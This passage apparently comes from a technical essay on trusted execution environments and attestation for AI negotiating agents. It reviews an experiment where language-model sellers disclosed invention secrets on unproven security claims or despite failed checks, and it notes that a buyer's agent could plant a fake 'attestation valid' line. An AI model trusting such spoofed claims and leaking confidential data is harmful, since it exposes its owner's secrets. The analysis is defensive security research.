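Stephenson and colleagues estimate the limit for five cloud providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They put the chance of detecting a single break-in at 0.5 per cent and, assuming that conspiracies are easier to detect, the chance of detecting three conspiring providers at 4.4 per cent. The penalty for each provider is the loss of all its future profit from TEE services, about $7.5 billion. These assumptions, which they call "somewhat ad hoc", give a limit of roughly $1 billion. If the three break-ins were detected independently, with no extra risk from conspiring, the same formula would give about $340 million.

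Splitting the secret also seems hard to combine with the bargaining, because the agents have to read the invention to negotiate over it. Several machines could compute on shares that none of them can read, but this would be very slow for a language model. Otherwise, one TEE has to hold the whole secret for a time, and an attacker who breaks that TEE can get the secret without accomplices.

The limit is far lower when the buyer holds the only machine. Suppose the contract sets a penalty of $1 million and the foundry has a 0.5 per cent chance of tracing a leak. With *k* equal to 1, the formula gives a limit of about $5,000. An attack that costs A raises the limit to

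(p · C + A) / (1 − p)

The equipment for reading a server's memory costs less than $1,000. If the buyer must also pay a specialist $50,000, the limit is about $56,000. But if the buyer can use one stolen key against ten suppliers, it spreads that cost over ten secrets. The foundry should therefore compare the limit with everything one successful attack would yield, though it can only guess how much that is.

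Agents also make mistakes. In the model, the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount. The seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so half the deals fall through, and a budget cap limits how much the buyer can overpay. If θ is again 0.6 and inventions are worth up to $100,000, the buyer still profits on average as long as the errors stay below $40,000 without a cap or $60,000 with one.

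Stephenson and colleagues go further in an appendix and conclude that the buyer can tolerate errors slightly larger than the whole surplus. That holds only if θ is below 6/11. Under their bargaining rule, this means the seller would make less than about 9 per cent of the invention's value on its own, which is unlikely to be typical. The model also treats errors as random, whereas the other side's agent may try to cause them. The foundry should give its agent a fixed minimum price that no argument in the negotiation can change.

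### When the counterparty is a language model

The foundry may let a sales agent built on a language model negotiate and decide what to disclose. The model computes the same way on an ordinary server as in a TEE, so its only evidence of where it is running is the text it is given.

Bottazzi and Park became interested in how models use such text after a trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026). They let language models negotiate under the rules that Stephenson and colleagues propose, expecting more cooperation. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, and Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models had not recognized that their messages were protected.

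In the main experiment, each of ten models played a seller's agent and replied to a buyer's agent that asked for the full technical details of an invention. The prompt explained the NDAI arrangement and told the model to balance progress on the deal against the risk of a leak. Each model ran five times on each combination of ten inventions and four scenarios, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each reply from 0 for no disclosure to 1 for full disclosure.

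| What the prompt stated | Result of the attestation check | Average disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a TEE | No check available | 0.303 |
| In a TEE | No check available | 0.445 |
| In a TEE | Passed | 0.468 |
| In a TEE | Failed | 0.091 |

The unsupported statement raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passed check added only 0.023. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, but GPT-5.2 still scored 0.437 when the other machine failed, which means it gave away a good deal of the secret.

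The small average effect of a passed check hides large differences between models:

| Model | Statement only | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

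Seven of the ten models disclosed more after a check passed, and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety.

The result for GPT-4o needs another explanation. Its median score after a passed check was zero, so at least half of its replies disclosed nothing, while others disclosed a lot. The model may often have reported the check's result without then answering the buyer. The scenarios with a check also included an instruction to run it and take the result into account, so they differed from the other scenarios in more than the check's result.

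Bottazzi and Park also describe the models as partly gullible because they disclosed more when given a statement without proof. But the statement was in the system prompt, where an agent's owner normally puts instructions, and an agent has some reason to believe its owner. Putting the same statement in a message from the buyer would test gullibility better.

No model ran in a TEE, and the check was a mock tool that returned a ready-made verdict, so the experiment measures how models react to a verdict, not whether they can examine a report. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a good negotiator might withhold details to get a better price even in a perfectly secure room.

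### Letting ordinary code decide

The foundry should have ordinary code check the report, because the check is exact arithmetic and a short program gets the same answer every time. A language model can easily misread one character in a long hash. It might also accept an excuse from the buyer's agent, such as a claim that the measurement changed because of a routine update. That claim would have no effect on a program that only compares two hashes.

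If the program only passes its verdict to the model, the model may respond as unpredictably as the models in the experiment did. It may also treat a line such as "attestation valid" in the buyer's message as the program's output. And a bare "true" leaves out which promise the report supports, who holds the machine and when the report expires.

The program should therefore control access to the data instead of advising the model. The sales agent can't open the cost sheet until the check passes, so it can't disclose the sheet before then, even if it misjudges the situation. Once the check passes, the program releases only the files the foundry has approved for that grade of evidence, and it cuts off access when the report expires.

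The program must also run somewhere the buyer doesn't control. If the foundry's sales agent runs inside a machine the buyer provides, the buyer could feed the agent a false verdict. The foundry should check that machine from its own computer before sending the agent there with the data.

The agent still has to use the protection, because it won't find the cheaper alloy if it keeps quiet even in a secure room. The foundry can tell its agent which figures it may discuss once the program has released them, then test the agent on invented cost sheets.

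### When both agents have to prove themselves

The buyer also has secrets, such as the highest price it would pay, and may want evidence about the foundry's agent in return. In mutual attestation, each side checks the other before either releases anything confidential.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a set of protocols for agents from different organizations. Every agent has an identity card, signed by a central registry, that links its public key to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. The card also lists the most that the agent may ever do. A separate program, which they call the kernel, holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf. When the buyer's agent contacts the foundry's, the exchange goes as follows:

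1. The buyer's kernel looks up both cards and checks the registry's signature, the expiry date and whether the registry has revoked either card.
2. It generates a random number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends it to the foundry's kernel.
3. The foundry's kernel checks the signature, then generates and signs a random number of its own. The buyer's kernel checks that signature in turn.
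4. The session allows only what both cards permit, and the foundry's own policy can narrow this further. If the buyer's agent may exchange messages, read drawings and place orders, but the foundry's agent may only exchange messages and read drawings, the two can't place orders in this session.
5. Each kernel issues a session token with those permissions and a time limit.

This gives the foundry less assurance than the name suggests. The registry checks the hash of the agent's code when it issues the card, but nothing in the exchange measures the code running now. Of the three options for protecting the key, a TEE is the strongest and an ordinary file with restricted access is the weakest. A buyer that keeps its key in such a file can use the key to sign for any software. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can't extract the key or take over the kernel, which excludes the case where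 the buyer is the attacker.

The exchange also looks weak as they describe it. Each side signs its own random number instead of the other side's, so a signature doesn't show that the signer is answering now. Someone who recorded an earlier exchange might replay it. The two kernels derive a shared secret by hashing both numbers and both signatures. All four cross the network, so an eavesdropper could compute the secret too unless the connection is encrypted. In this position paper, Zou and colleagues leave formal verification, speed measurements and simulated attacks to later work.

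The foundry could still use the cards to establish which company it is dealing with. To get evidence about the filter, it would also need an attestation report that covers the buyer's kernel and wrapper and contains a hash of the key on the card. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of trusted hardware for agents, describes Omega, which comes closer to this because messages between agents include a commitment to the sender's full software configuration.

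Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, treats mutual attestation as two independent one-way checks, but points out that the reference values can be circular. Suppose the buyer's and the foundry's agents both run in TEEs, and each program must contain the other's expected hash. Writing the foundry's hash into the buyer's program changes the buyer's hash. The foundry's program then needs the new value, which changes the foundry's hash, and so on without end.

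Imamura's solution gives each program the material to reconstruct the other's source code, using the technique that lets a program print its own source code. Each program then rebuilds the other and computes the expected hash itself. He demonstrated this with two AWS Nitro Enclaves, each of which rebuilt the other's image exactly. Rebuilding the images took about 100 times as long as reconstructing and hashing the source code alone, and any change to one program currently requires regenerating both.

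Two firms can usually avoid the problem more simply. If each firm's own computer does the checking from outside the TEE, it can store the other side's expected hash without changing any measured program. If the protected programs must check each other, both firms can run the same image, with one configured as buyer and the other as supplier. Each program then checks that the other's measurement matches its own. Imamura lists this among the existing approaches and objects that every image must include the code for every role. That seems a minor drawback when there are only two roles and the firms' private prompts stay outside the image.

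One side still has to show its evidence first. Birkholz and colleagues note that this evidence must be safe to show to a party that side doesn't yet trust, since a report can reveal outdated firmware and help an attacker choose a method. In the foundry's case, the buyer should probably go first because it is asking for the cost data, and it should install any outstanding updates beforehand.
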